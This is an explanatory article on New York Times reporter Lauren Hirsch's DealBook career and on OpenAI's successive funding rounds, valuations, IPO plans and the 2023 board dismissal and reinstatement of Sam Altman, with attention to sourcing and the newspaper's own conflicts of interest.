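# Lauren Hirsch's DealBook reporting on OpenAI financing and AI dealmaking

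## Lauren Hirsch's career and how DealBook reports on deals

Lauren Hirsch is a business journalist at The New York Times. Since August 2020 she has covered mergers, financings and boardrooms for DealBook, the newspaper's newsletter and section on deals, finance and business policy. DealBook now also covers artificial intelligence, largely because AI companies raise so much money. The best-known of them, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, grew by selling shares privately, and a private company has to publish very little about its finances. Outsiders first learned much of what they know about who funded OpenAI, on what terms, and who controls it from reporters with sources close to the deals. Control of the company became front-page news in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

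The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin founded DealBook in 2001. In *Sorkin looks back at DealBook's founding as it turns 25*, Roush (2026) reports Sorkin's recollection that an assistant to the chief executive of one of America's largest companies called about a week after the launch. DealBook's intended readers are still executives, who are also the people it covers.

### From retail mergers to The Times

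Hirsch went to business school before she became a journalist. She studied comparative literature at Cornell University, wrote for the college newspaper and graduated in 2007. According to the Tuck School of Business' profile *Lauren Hirsch*, she already wanted to be a reporter but thought journalism school was an unpredictable path. She worked for a few years at the publisher Random House, first in contracts and then on e-books, before going to Tuck, Dartmouth College's business school. With an M.B.A., she could still go into marketing or consulting if she did not become a reporter. She spent her summer internship on the business side of CNN in Atlanta, wishing she were on the reporting side.

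She finished the degree in 2012 and joined Mergermarket, a trade publication on mergers and acquisitions, as a reporter and later an editor. In 2015 she moved to Reuters, where she covered mergers and initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in the consumer and retail industries, and later led the deals team. The scoops she lists from those years are Bass Pro Shops' purchase of Cabela's, the purchase of Popeyes by Burger King's parent company, and the confidential filing by Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to go public. American rules allow a company to send draft offering papers to the regulator privately, so until the company publishes them, a reporter can learn of the plan only from someone who knows about it.

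The Org's *Lauren Hirsch*, a directory entry, dates her time at the television network CNBC from September 2017 to August 2020. She was the first to report that the toy retailer Toys "R" Us was weighing bankruptcy. Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists, reported when DealBook hired her that she had started at CNBC covering consumer companies and retail and had moved to business and politics by the time she left. A biography on Podchaser credits her with breaking the news, at The Times, of JetBlue's $3.6 billion bid for Spirit Airlines and the $11 billion leveraged buyout of Dunkin' Brands (a purchase made mostly with borrowed money). The biographies agree on dates, but such profiles usually start from what their subjects supply, so "first to report" is best read as Hirsch's own account of her record.

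Apart from Snap, hardly any of this coverage concerns technology companies. The doughnut, toy, fishing tackle and airline businesses have little in common except that someone was buying, selling or rescuing them.

### The Twitter bid

Hirsch applied that background to a technology company when she covered Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Emmett Lindner interviewed her about the coverage while Musk's offer stood at $43 billion, and Talking Biz News published an excerpt. She said she covers anything to do with deals and "fell into" the story when DealBook wrote about Musk's disclosure that he was Twitter's largest individual shareholder. She happened to have sources and understood corporate governance and mergers, but she had spent little time on Musk himself. "I tend to cover very stable things, and he is not that," she told Lindner. She called the adjustment a tough experience and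 said it was hard at times to know what was real.

Knowing governance and merger law helps a reporter decide what to ask about a bid. Directors of a public company that receives a bid have to judge whether the price is good enough for shareholders and whether the bidder can pay, and settle what the bidder will owe if the deal collapses. A reporter who knows this can ask a source about each point and tell a serious negotiation from a public performance.

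The Times covered the last days before the deal in the same way. The Associated Press article *Twitter in talks with Musk over bid to buy platform* (2022) cites a Times report that Twitter's board and Musk had negotiated into the early hours of Monday, April 25, and were discussing a timetable and fees in case a signed agreement later failed. The Times attributed this to unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. Musk had announced $46.5 billion in financing the week before, which put pressure on the board to negotiate. Twitter agreed to the sale, at about $44 billion, the same day as the report, which confirmed that the two sides had been negotiating. The Associated Press credited the newspaper but no particular reporter, so the article shows how The Times covered the bid but not what Hirsch contributed, although she helped lead that coverage according to her Podchaser biography.

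### Choosing stories

In a January 2025 interview on Press Profiles, a podcast of interviews with journalists, Hirsch described her daily work. Roush (2025) summarized the episode in *Hirsch explains how Dealbook at NY Times works*, reporting that the newsletter focuses on the day's biggest business news that corporate executives care about. Hirsch tends to follow several stories at once, and she called deciding which will matter "an art" that depends on feeling out the rhythm of the day's news.

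She also explained what the staff mean by a "take", the angle that sets a DealBook item apart from competitors' coverage of the same event. A take starts from what the people in the room would talk about if they spoke honestly, and from the questions they want answered. In a hypothetical merger, for example, most outlets would report the price within minutes, while DealBook might explain why the seller gave in now or which director held out. Hirsch thinks human drama draws readers in, and she compared a good story to a high school gossip session, according to the notes for the Press Profiles episode *Inside the NY Times DealBook with Lauren Hirsch* (2025).

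DealBook chooses items that interest executives and investors, so its AI coverage is probably strong on prices, investors and power struggles, and thinner on matters that no deal has brought up. This is a guess based on the newsletter's format and doesn't indicate what its writers think. The episode notes list Hirsch's interest in the media and sports industries, her approach to breaking stories and her failed spell as a debt collector, but do not mention AI. Hirsch has made no known public remarks on AI, its governance or its safety.

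### AI stories, team bylines and unnamed sources

There is no reliable count of the AI articles published under Hirsch's name since 2023, her co-authors on them, or how many were team newsletters. *Wall Street goes gaga for Elon Musk's SpaceX*, from mid-2026, is the clearest example of an article closely related to the subject that carries her name alone. It describes how banks were selling shares in Musk's rocket company ahead of what was then expected to be the largest public offering ever. Musk had hired 23 banks and brokerages. Goldman Sachs had filled its lobby with rocket ships, Bank of America planned to light the spire of its midtown tower to look like a launch, and JPMorgan Chase was preparing a sales pitch to thousands of clients at its headquarters.

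The story is about Wall Street and its fees. It involves AI because SpaceX had that February bought xAI, Musk's AI company, along with the social network X (formerly Twitter), as MediaPost noted in *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs*. An investor in SpaceX was therefore also investing in an AI developer. The story shows that Hirsch's beat overlaps with AI, but one story is far too little to support any general description of how she covers it.

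Much of DealBook's AI news appears under a team byline, which all the writers of a newsletter edition share. The byline shows that each person listed worked on the edition, but not who reported which item. *OpenAI secures another giant funding deal*, published by OODA Loop, quotes a passage from DealBook's August 2025 report on OpenAI's fund-raising. The passage uses the phrase "DealBook has learned", which credits the newsletter as a whole. Hirsch may have contributed a great deal to that report or nothing at all.

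Unnamed sources call for a different kind of care. People who know about a deal before its announcement have usually promised to keep quiet, and a newspaper that named them would soon have none. What it can do is give their number and roughly how they know. In 2026 The Times reported that Musk was requiring banks, law firms, auditors and other advisers on the SpaceX offering to buy subscriptions to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In TechSpot's account of that article, four people familiar with the matter described the requirement. Three of them also said that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars and had begun building Grok into their computer systems. (Nothing ties Hirsch to that article.)

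Readers can see from the two numbers that the second claim has slightly less support than the first. They can't see whether the four people learned of the demand separately or in the same meeting, or what they stood to gain by talking. An adviser who resented the condition, for example, would have had a reason to make it public.

Repeated coverage adds less evidence than it seems to, because several outlets may rely on the same reporting. TechSpot filed the story under "rumor mill" and MediaPost wrote that Musk was "reportedly" giving the instruction, but both relied on The Times and its four sources. Stories about AI financing spread in the same way, and a figure that appears in dozens of places may go back to a single conversation. A later filing, contract or company statement is much better confirmation than another article.

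### The newspaper's own stake

The Times covers OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and sued both for copyright infringement in 2023. It regularly discloses the suit in its AI coverage, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler guessed he had read the notice a couple of hundred times.

In May 2025 The New York Times Company signed its first licensing agreement with an AI company, a multiyear deal with Amazon. The deal covers editorial content from the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon may use the material to train its own models, and services such as Alexa may produce summaries and short excerpts from it, according to Reilly, in *The New York Times inks deal with Amazon to license content*. The Times is suing two other large technology companies, including OpenAI, over the same kind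 of use. Amazon has since invested in OpenAI, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round*.

The lawsuit was still under way on February 27, 2026, when the newspaper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, spoke at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). By then The Times was also suing Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. It is unclear whether the OpenAI case has moved closer to a trial or a settlement since then.

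Sulzberger has publicly argued that other publishers should fight too. In his essay, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, he also says he believes AI can do a great deal of good, and his staff use it in reporting, editing and distribution. In Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*, the chief executive presents human expertise as the company's protection against AI-generated content. The Times therefore has a financial interest in how courts and customers treat companies like OpenAI.

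How much the lawsuit should lower a reader's trust depends on the claim. It gives the newspaper no obvious reason to misreport the size of a funding round, and investors who took part would notice the error. Choices of emphasis, such as which company's troubles lead the newsletter, are harder to check. Readers can learn of the newspaper's interest from the disclosure notice, but not whether that interest affected the coverage.

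### How a private company raises money

A private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so it raises money in rounds by selling new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. The headline number is usually the post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by that price, including the new money. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, its post-money valuation was $157 billion, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI closes record US$6.6b raising, hits US$157b valuation*. Without the new money, the investors had valued the existing business at $150.4 billion. In a plain sale of shares, $6.6 billion at that price would buy about 4.2 percent of the company. The $157 billion valuation therefore applies to the whole company a price that a small group agreed to for a small stake, and that price would also cover any special rights attached to the stake.

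In a tender offer, by contrast, investors buy existing shares. In OpenAI's case they buy mostly from employees, who otherwise have no easy way to sell. The money goes to the sellers and none goes to the company, but the sale still sets a price and therefore a valuation. An employee tender earlier in 2024 had valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A reader who sees only that a deal "values" the company at some figure cannot tell whether the company raised any money.

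Annualized revenue takes recent revenue, often from a single month, and scales it up to a year. According to eWeek, OpenAI said in 2026 that its monthly revenue was $2 billion, or $24 billion annualized. The Information, in *OpenAI CEO and CFO Diverge on IPO Timing*, put the figure at $25 billion for February 2026, nearly four times that of a year before, and noted growing scrutiny of how OpenAI and its rival Anthropic calculate it. The measure suits a fast-growing company because last year's accounts would understate its current size. But it assumes that the month was typical and that customers will stay, and it leaves out costs. OpenAI was still losing money. The measure can also make a very young business look established. OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualized revenue within weeks of starting, which requires a little over $8 million in one month.

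## How OpenAI raised money and what its investors received

OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold, from about $86 billion in an employee tender offer in late 2023 to $852 billion in March 2026. Investors received shares, and several also negotiated conditions, such as a deadline for OpenAI to change its legal form or a payment that depends on a stock market listing. No known article under Hirsch's name covers any of these financings. DealBook's main contribution was an exclusive in August 2025, and The Times also published some of the most useful figures.

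### The employee sale and the $157 billion round

Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, led the buyers in the employee tender. The board dismissed Altman that November, before the sale closed. Many of the employees who demanded his return therefore also had a payout at stake. Accounts of OpenAI's valuation in the sale differ slightly, and Mathews (2024), in *IT’S OFFICIAL*, puts it at about $80 billion.

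Thrive led again in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to Mathews, Bloomberg reported the round first, and OpenAI did not name the investors. Bloomberg's list included the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Microsoft. Nvidia and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing, were therefore already investing in it.

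The Times reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached $300 million in August 2024 and that the company projected $11.6 billion for 2025. OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion for 2024 as a whole. The valuation was therefore 42 times expected 2024 revenue but 13.5 times projected 2025 revenue. The lower multiple depends on revenue tripling in a year. Mathews puts Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 5.3 times projected revenue and Nvidia at roughly 16 times.

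Brad Gerstner, chief executive of Altimeter, which invested in the round, defended the price at a conference that day. He conceded that people were "shocked at 150 billion bucks" (Los Angeles Times, 2024), but argued that ten times projected revenue was not exorbitant for a company about to go public, citing Google and Facebook as precedents. At a $150 billion valuation, that multiple would require $15 billion in revenue, and the projection was well below that. The projection was more accurate than his calculation, as OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $13 billion by July 2025.

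The $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in 2024 would turn into debt unless it became a for-profit company within two years, a term that mattered more for governance than the price did. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors' returns were capped. Unlike shareholders, lenders to a struggling company can ask for their money back, usually with interest and ahead of the shareholders. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, it would have owed $6.6 billion that it had probably already spent, and would have had to look for new money just after failing to give its last investors what they wanted.

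The board could still refuse to change the company's form, but an ordinary investor protection now put pressure on that decision. Refusing had a known cost and a deadline of October 2026, and the directors deciding whether the change served the nonprofit's mission were also responsible for keeping the company solvent.

Coverage of the round mentioned safety only as background. Mathews noted that some insiders thought the company's commitment to safety had slipped as it rushed to release products. None of the terms that became public dealt with safety.

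### SoftBank's $40 billion and an earlier deadline

SoftBank led the next round, which OpenAI announced on March 31, 2025. The round was for $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money, and was the largest private financing on record at the time. Ghaffary (2025) writes in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* that the investors would pay in two parts. SoftBank would first put in $7.5 billion and a syndicate of other investors $2.5 billion. By the end of the year, SoftBank would add $22.5 billion and the syndicate $7.5 billion.

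Only a quarter of the headline amount was due at once, and part of the rest depended on OpenAI's legal form. If OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025, SoftBank could cut its total from $30 billion to $20 billion, and OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference. The 2024 investors had given OpenAI until October 2026, so SoftBank's option moved the effective deadline up by about ten months and put another $10 billion at risk. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, before SoftBank could use the option.

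Ghaffary learned of the option from one unnamed person with knowledge of the agreement. Bloomberg published the story and had also reported, five days before the announcement, that the deal was close. DealBook does not appear to have contributed to either report.

### DealBook's August 2025 exclusive

On August 1, 2025, DealBook reported that OpenAI had raised $8.3 billion months ahead of schedule. Dragoneer Investment Group, which had earlier backed Spotify and Uber, provided $2.8 billion of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Raises New Funding to Hit $300 Billion Valuation* quotes DealBook calling this an "astonishing check" for a single venture fund. The investment was about a tenth of Dragoneer's funds. At a $300 billion valuation, it would have bought a little under one percent of OpenAI.

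OpenAI and SoftBank had set the $300 billion valuation in March. The $8.3 billion was part of the same $40 billion plan and slightly more than the $7.5 billion the syndicate still owed. Some retellings make the valuation sound new. The PYMNTS headline has OpenAI raising money "to hit" $300 billion, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly raised $8.3 billion at a $300 billion valuation* describes the deal as pushing the valuation to that level. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*, correctly describes the valuation as unchanged.

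DealBook added details about how OpenAI divided the round among investors. The round was five times oversubscribed, meaning that investors had asked for about five times as many shares as OpenAI was selling, or more than $40 billion worth. That number overstates real demand somewhat, because investors who expect smaller allocations tend to ask for more than they want. But demand was strong enough for OpenAI to choose among investors, and it gave some early backers less than they had hoped for to make room for new ones. Some of those early backers were frustrated, according to Smith.

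The newcomers included the mutual fund company T. Rowe Price and two private equity firms, Blackstone and TPG. The Decoder reports that OpenAI valued the private equity firms because they could introduce ChatGPT at companies they owned in health care, finance and manufacturing. In effect, OpenAI was using the share sale to find customers. OpenAI had no reason to publicize the early backers' complaints, which suggests that some of DealBook's sources were outside the company.

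The exclusive also reported that annualized revenue had risen from $10 billion in June to $13 billion and might pass $20 billion by the end of the year. Paying business users had grown from 3 million to 5 million within a few months. Shortly before, The Information had put annualized revenue at about $12 billion. The Decoder gives expected cash burn (spending in excess of income) of $8 billion for 2025, $1 billion more than OpenAI had forecast at the start of the year.

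It is unclear who wrote the exclusive. Smith and PYMNTS credit DealBook, The Decoder credits The Times, and none names a reporter, so there is no good reason to credit Hirsch in particular.

Two of the three retellings touch on governance by mentioning OpenAI's talks with Microsoft, which had to approve the restructuring. None mentions safety.

### The $122 billion round

Employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation in October 2025. OpenAI spent the winter arranging a new round, and by the end of March 2026 it had commitments of $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, about three times the amount raised in SoftBank's earlier round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, so three companies supplied 90 percent of the money. SoftBank co-led the round, according to Wealth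 Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*.

Venture and investment firms provided about $10 billion near the end of the fundraising. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price as co-leads of that portion. DealBook's exclusive eight months earlier had listed TPG and T. Rowe Price as new investors. Wealthy individuals added $3 billion.

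The coverage contains two valuations that are easy to confuse. Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding from Amazon, NVIDIA, SoftBank* first reported $110 billion in funding at a valuation of $730 billion, then updated the valuation to $852 billion, the post-money figure, which adds the new $122 billion to the $730 billion. The new investors would own about 14 percent of OpenAI if all the money arrives and the deal is a plain sale of shares.

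Amazon had not yet paid its last $35 billion, more than a quarter of the round, which depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without it, the commitments come to $87 billion. The 2024 and 2025 deals had rewarded OpenAI for changing its legal form, while Amazon's condition rewards a listing or a technical advance, either of which a company could reach more easily by rushing. It is not public whether the contract sets any safety requirements for reaching the milestone.

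Bloomberg and CNBC reported most of the details, and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, confirmed the last portion on television. DealBook had much less chance of an exclusive here than it had the previous August.

### Data centers and suppliers that invest

Most of this money pays for computing. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion over four years building data centers in the United States. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. PYMNTS reported that by that summer the partners had scaled back their near-term goal amid disagreement over sites.

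Much of the construction is paid for with borrowed money, often borrowed by companies other than OpenAI. SoftBank disclosed that it would borrow the money for its first payment in the $40 billion round from Mizuho Bank and other lenders. Oracle, which builds and rents out data centers for OpenAI, sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. Both companies must repay their lenders whatever happens to OpenAI. SoftBank is counting on OpenAI's growth to help it do so, and Oracle is counting on OpenAI's rent.

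OpenAI has promised to spend far more than it has raised. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note from a research firm that tracks private companies, puts the company's infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion, more than nine times the $122 billion round. The obligations fall due over many years, and companies sometimes renegotiate such contracts, but OpenAI's current revenue cannot cover them.

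Such deals raise concerns about circular financing. If a chipmaker buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares and OpenAI spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion in sales and still owns the shares. Investors may take those sales as a sign of strong demand, although the chipmaker paid for them itself. The arrangement works as long as OpenAI grows, but if OpenAI falters, the chipmaker loses a customer and an investment at the same time. Makers of telephone equipment suffered similar losses around 2000, when customers that had borrowed from them to buy equipment went bankrupt.

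Nvidia's plans for OpenAI were similar to the example. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems. It invested $30 billion in the 2026 round. Amazon, the largest investor in that round, also sells cloud computing to OpenAI.

Nvidia has replied that it does not rely on financing its customers to increase its sales, and that the companies it invests in earn most of their revenue from others. Altman addressed OpenAI's ability to pay in November 2025, writing that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Fast Company Middle East reports that Bernstein considered new funding good news for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle because it showed that OpenAI could pay for the capacity it was ordering. Analysts at HSBC and Deutsche Bank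 thought that OpenAI and similar developers might need hundreds of billions more for computing before they made a profit.

Nvidia's reply addresses the charge that it is inventing its own sales, since OpenAI does have hundreds of millions of users and large revenue from outsiders. But it does little to address the second danger, that so many companies depend on the same customer. Bernstein's point has the same weakness, because a customer's ability to pay is only somewhat reassuring when part of the money came from suppliers. Share prices gave some indication of the exposure on December 4, 2026, after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12 percent. Nvidia's fell 8 percent, though its chief executive's Senate testimony the day before was another reason to sell.

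### The delayed public offering and the stalled round

Reuters reported the first plans for a public offering in October 2025, the month OpenAI completed its restructuring. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026 at a valuation of up to $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly planning 2026-2027 IPO at valuation of up to $1T* (2025). OpenAI filed confidentially before then, on June 8, 2026, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as lead banks, and publicly acknowledged the filing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

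Within three weeks the plan was in doubt. The Times reported that advisers had given Altman a choice between listing sooner at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 for $1 trillion. Altman told them that anything below $1 trillion was a nonstarter, according to Quartz's (2026) account of the Times article. The advisers saw the trading of SpaceX's shares as one warning sign, so SpaceX's offering was now affecting OpenAI's. Hirsch had covered the SpaceX deal from the banks' side, but that does not make the OpenAI report hers. Quartz compares the $1 trillion target with a valuation of $730 billion and finds a gap of nearly $270 billion. The gap is $148 billion when measured from the $852 billion valuation, which includes the money raised in March.

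In July, PitchBook (2026) gave OpenAI 4.53 out of 10 on its own measure of business quality, a low score due partly to governance. In an earlier note, PitchBook (2026) pointed out that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds an undisclosed number of warrants (rights to acquire more shares later). Other shareholders therefore cannot work out how far their stakes might shrink. PitchBook also treats the 2023 board crisis as a risk to investors' money.

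With the listing postponed, OpenAI returned to private investors. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). The Financial Times, which broke the story, spoke to six people familiar with the fund-raising. Citing that report, Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early December. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders.

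The price was not obviously the problem. Compared with the revenue figures reported closest to each deal, OpenAI was asking for less than it had received in March:

| Financing | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $3.6 billion | 44 |
| August 2025 | $300 billion | $13 billion | 23 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| December 2026 (incomplete) | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

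Investors had lost confidence in OpenAI's revenue figures. According to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI told them in September that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. The correction meant that a $1.4 trillion valuation was 28 times revenue instead of about 20. Cutting the valuation to $1.25 trillion lowered the multiple to 25, which offset less than half of the increase.

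Revenue then stopped growing. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model. The operating loss for the previous quarter was $13.5 billion, more than a quarter's revenue at that rate, $12.5 billion. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $8 billion it had expected to burn in 2025.

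Investors also had an alternative to OpenAI once Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Anyone who wanted to own part of an AI developer could now buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times.

A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover nearly three years of spending at the 2026 rate. OpenAI said its revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and its reduced valuation is still 47 percent above the one in March.

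OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on leaked figures and can't easily tell how OpenAI calculates its revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a method that adds current subscriptions to a forecast of customers' product use, which would make part of the figure a prediction. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. It will have to publish audited accounts to sell shares to the public.

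## Who controls OpenAI: the 2023 board crisis and the restructuring

OpenAI's investors have never chosen its directors. They supplied billions of dollars on terms that left a nonprofit board in charge. Many of them learned how little say they had on November 17, 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days. OpenAI later tried to end the nonprofit's control but gave up in May 2025 under pressure from two state attorneys general.

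Hirsch has no confirmed byline on The Times's reports about the crisis, the restructuring or Elon Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it set up a for-profit subsidiary because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a ceiling on returns, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors had a ceiling of 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower ceilings in later rounds.

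The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duties to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

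A majority of the directors could also add or remove board members, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from around the time of the crisis that describes the board as "answerable only to itself". In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote directors out. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no such vote and no board seat. Investors held a share of the profits that gave them no influence over decisions (Mathews, 2023), though news reports often described Microsoft as owning 49 percent of the subsidiary.

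Altman had no equity in the company either, and he presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) quoted the remark in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, after the board tried to remove him.

### Five days in November 2023

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who quit in protest.

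Microsoft learned of the board's decision moments before the public did, according to Sherwood News. An investor told Mathews that OpenAI had not kept its backers informed. The backers had no vote to reverse the decision.

They did have practical leverage. Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and a buyer was unlikely to pay that for a company whose staff were walking out. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. The board refused, and on Sunday evening it named Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, as the company's second interim chief executive in two days.

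Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. By Monday morning nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, according to *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblin, Granville and Karaian, 2023). Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

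Nadella's offer left the directors with a much worse choice than the one they had faced on Friday. If they held firm, they could keep legal control of a company with almost no employees while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. That would have been a poor result even for a director who cared only about safety.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board during Musk's takeover, which Hirsch had helped cover the year before.

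The investors got Altman back as chief executive but gained no formal power. A week later, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft, Thrive, Khosla Ventures or Sequoia Capital. During the talks, Mathews had argued that Altman's return would prove the structure a failure by showing that OpenAI could not take billions from a large corporation and stay free of its control. That argument slightly overstates Microsoft's influence. Microsoft's offer worked because the employees were willing to leave for their own reasons, including loyalty to Altman and shares they were about to sell.

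### The board's reasons and its critics

The directors' only public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples.

Farrow and Marantz (2026) report in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* that Sutskever sent fellow directors about seventy pages of internal messages and notes in autumn 2023. He alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety procedures. "Lying" was the first item on a list of Altman's habits.

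Altman had also been trying to remove Toner, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which cites Times reporting. She had co-written a paper that he thought criticized OpenAI's safety work, and he reprimanded her for it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that a source told The New Yorker he had played directors off against each other to get her removed. If the source was right, the directors had caught him misleading them about each other.

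The critics' strongest evidence came from inside the company. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or OpenAI's financial, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Shear, whom the board had just hired, wrote that it had not dismissed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* concludes that the official statements together all but exonerated Altman.

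Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, accused the board of "stunningly poor governance", according to The Information. One expert told Fortune (2023) that it was unusual for people who provide so much capital to have no say in how a company uses it. That describes the structure fairly, but the investors had accepted these terms in writing.

Shear's denial and Sutskever's allegations can both be true. Shear ruled out a dispute over a particular safety decision, while Sutskever complained that the board could not trust what Altman told it, including about safety. Directors who meet occasionally depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, so the board had a serious reason to act if it believed the memos. But it did not disclose that reason for five days, while asking nearly 800 people to accept his firing. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker that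 the board had turned out to be unable to fire Altman, and that this was bad.

In *What's the real Frankenstein monster of AI*, former labor secretary Robert Reich blamed part of this on the business press, which he said treated success as making money and dismissed the nonprofit board as "convoluted". His complaint does not fit the Times explainer by Koblin and colleagues, which began its account of the dismissal with Sutskever's alarm about the technology's risks and ended with the industry's split over how fast to proceed. Mickle, Metz and colleagues (2023) wrote the newspaper's longer reconstruction, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither Times article credits Hirsch. It is unclear how DealBook's newsletter described the board's power that week.

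### The first plan and the price of control

In December 2024 OpenAI described a plan under which its for-profit arm would run itself, while the nonprofit would keep a block of shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said the change would let it raise money as its competitors did. Investors in its $6.6 billion round were also pressing for the change, because their money would become debt if OpenAI kept its old structure.

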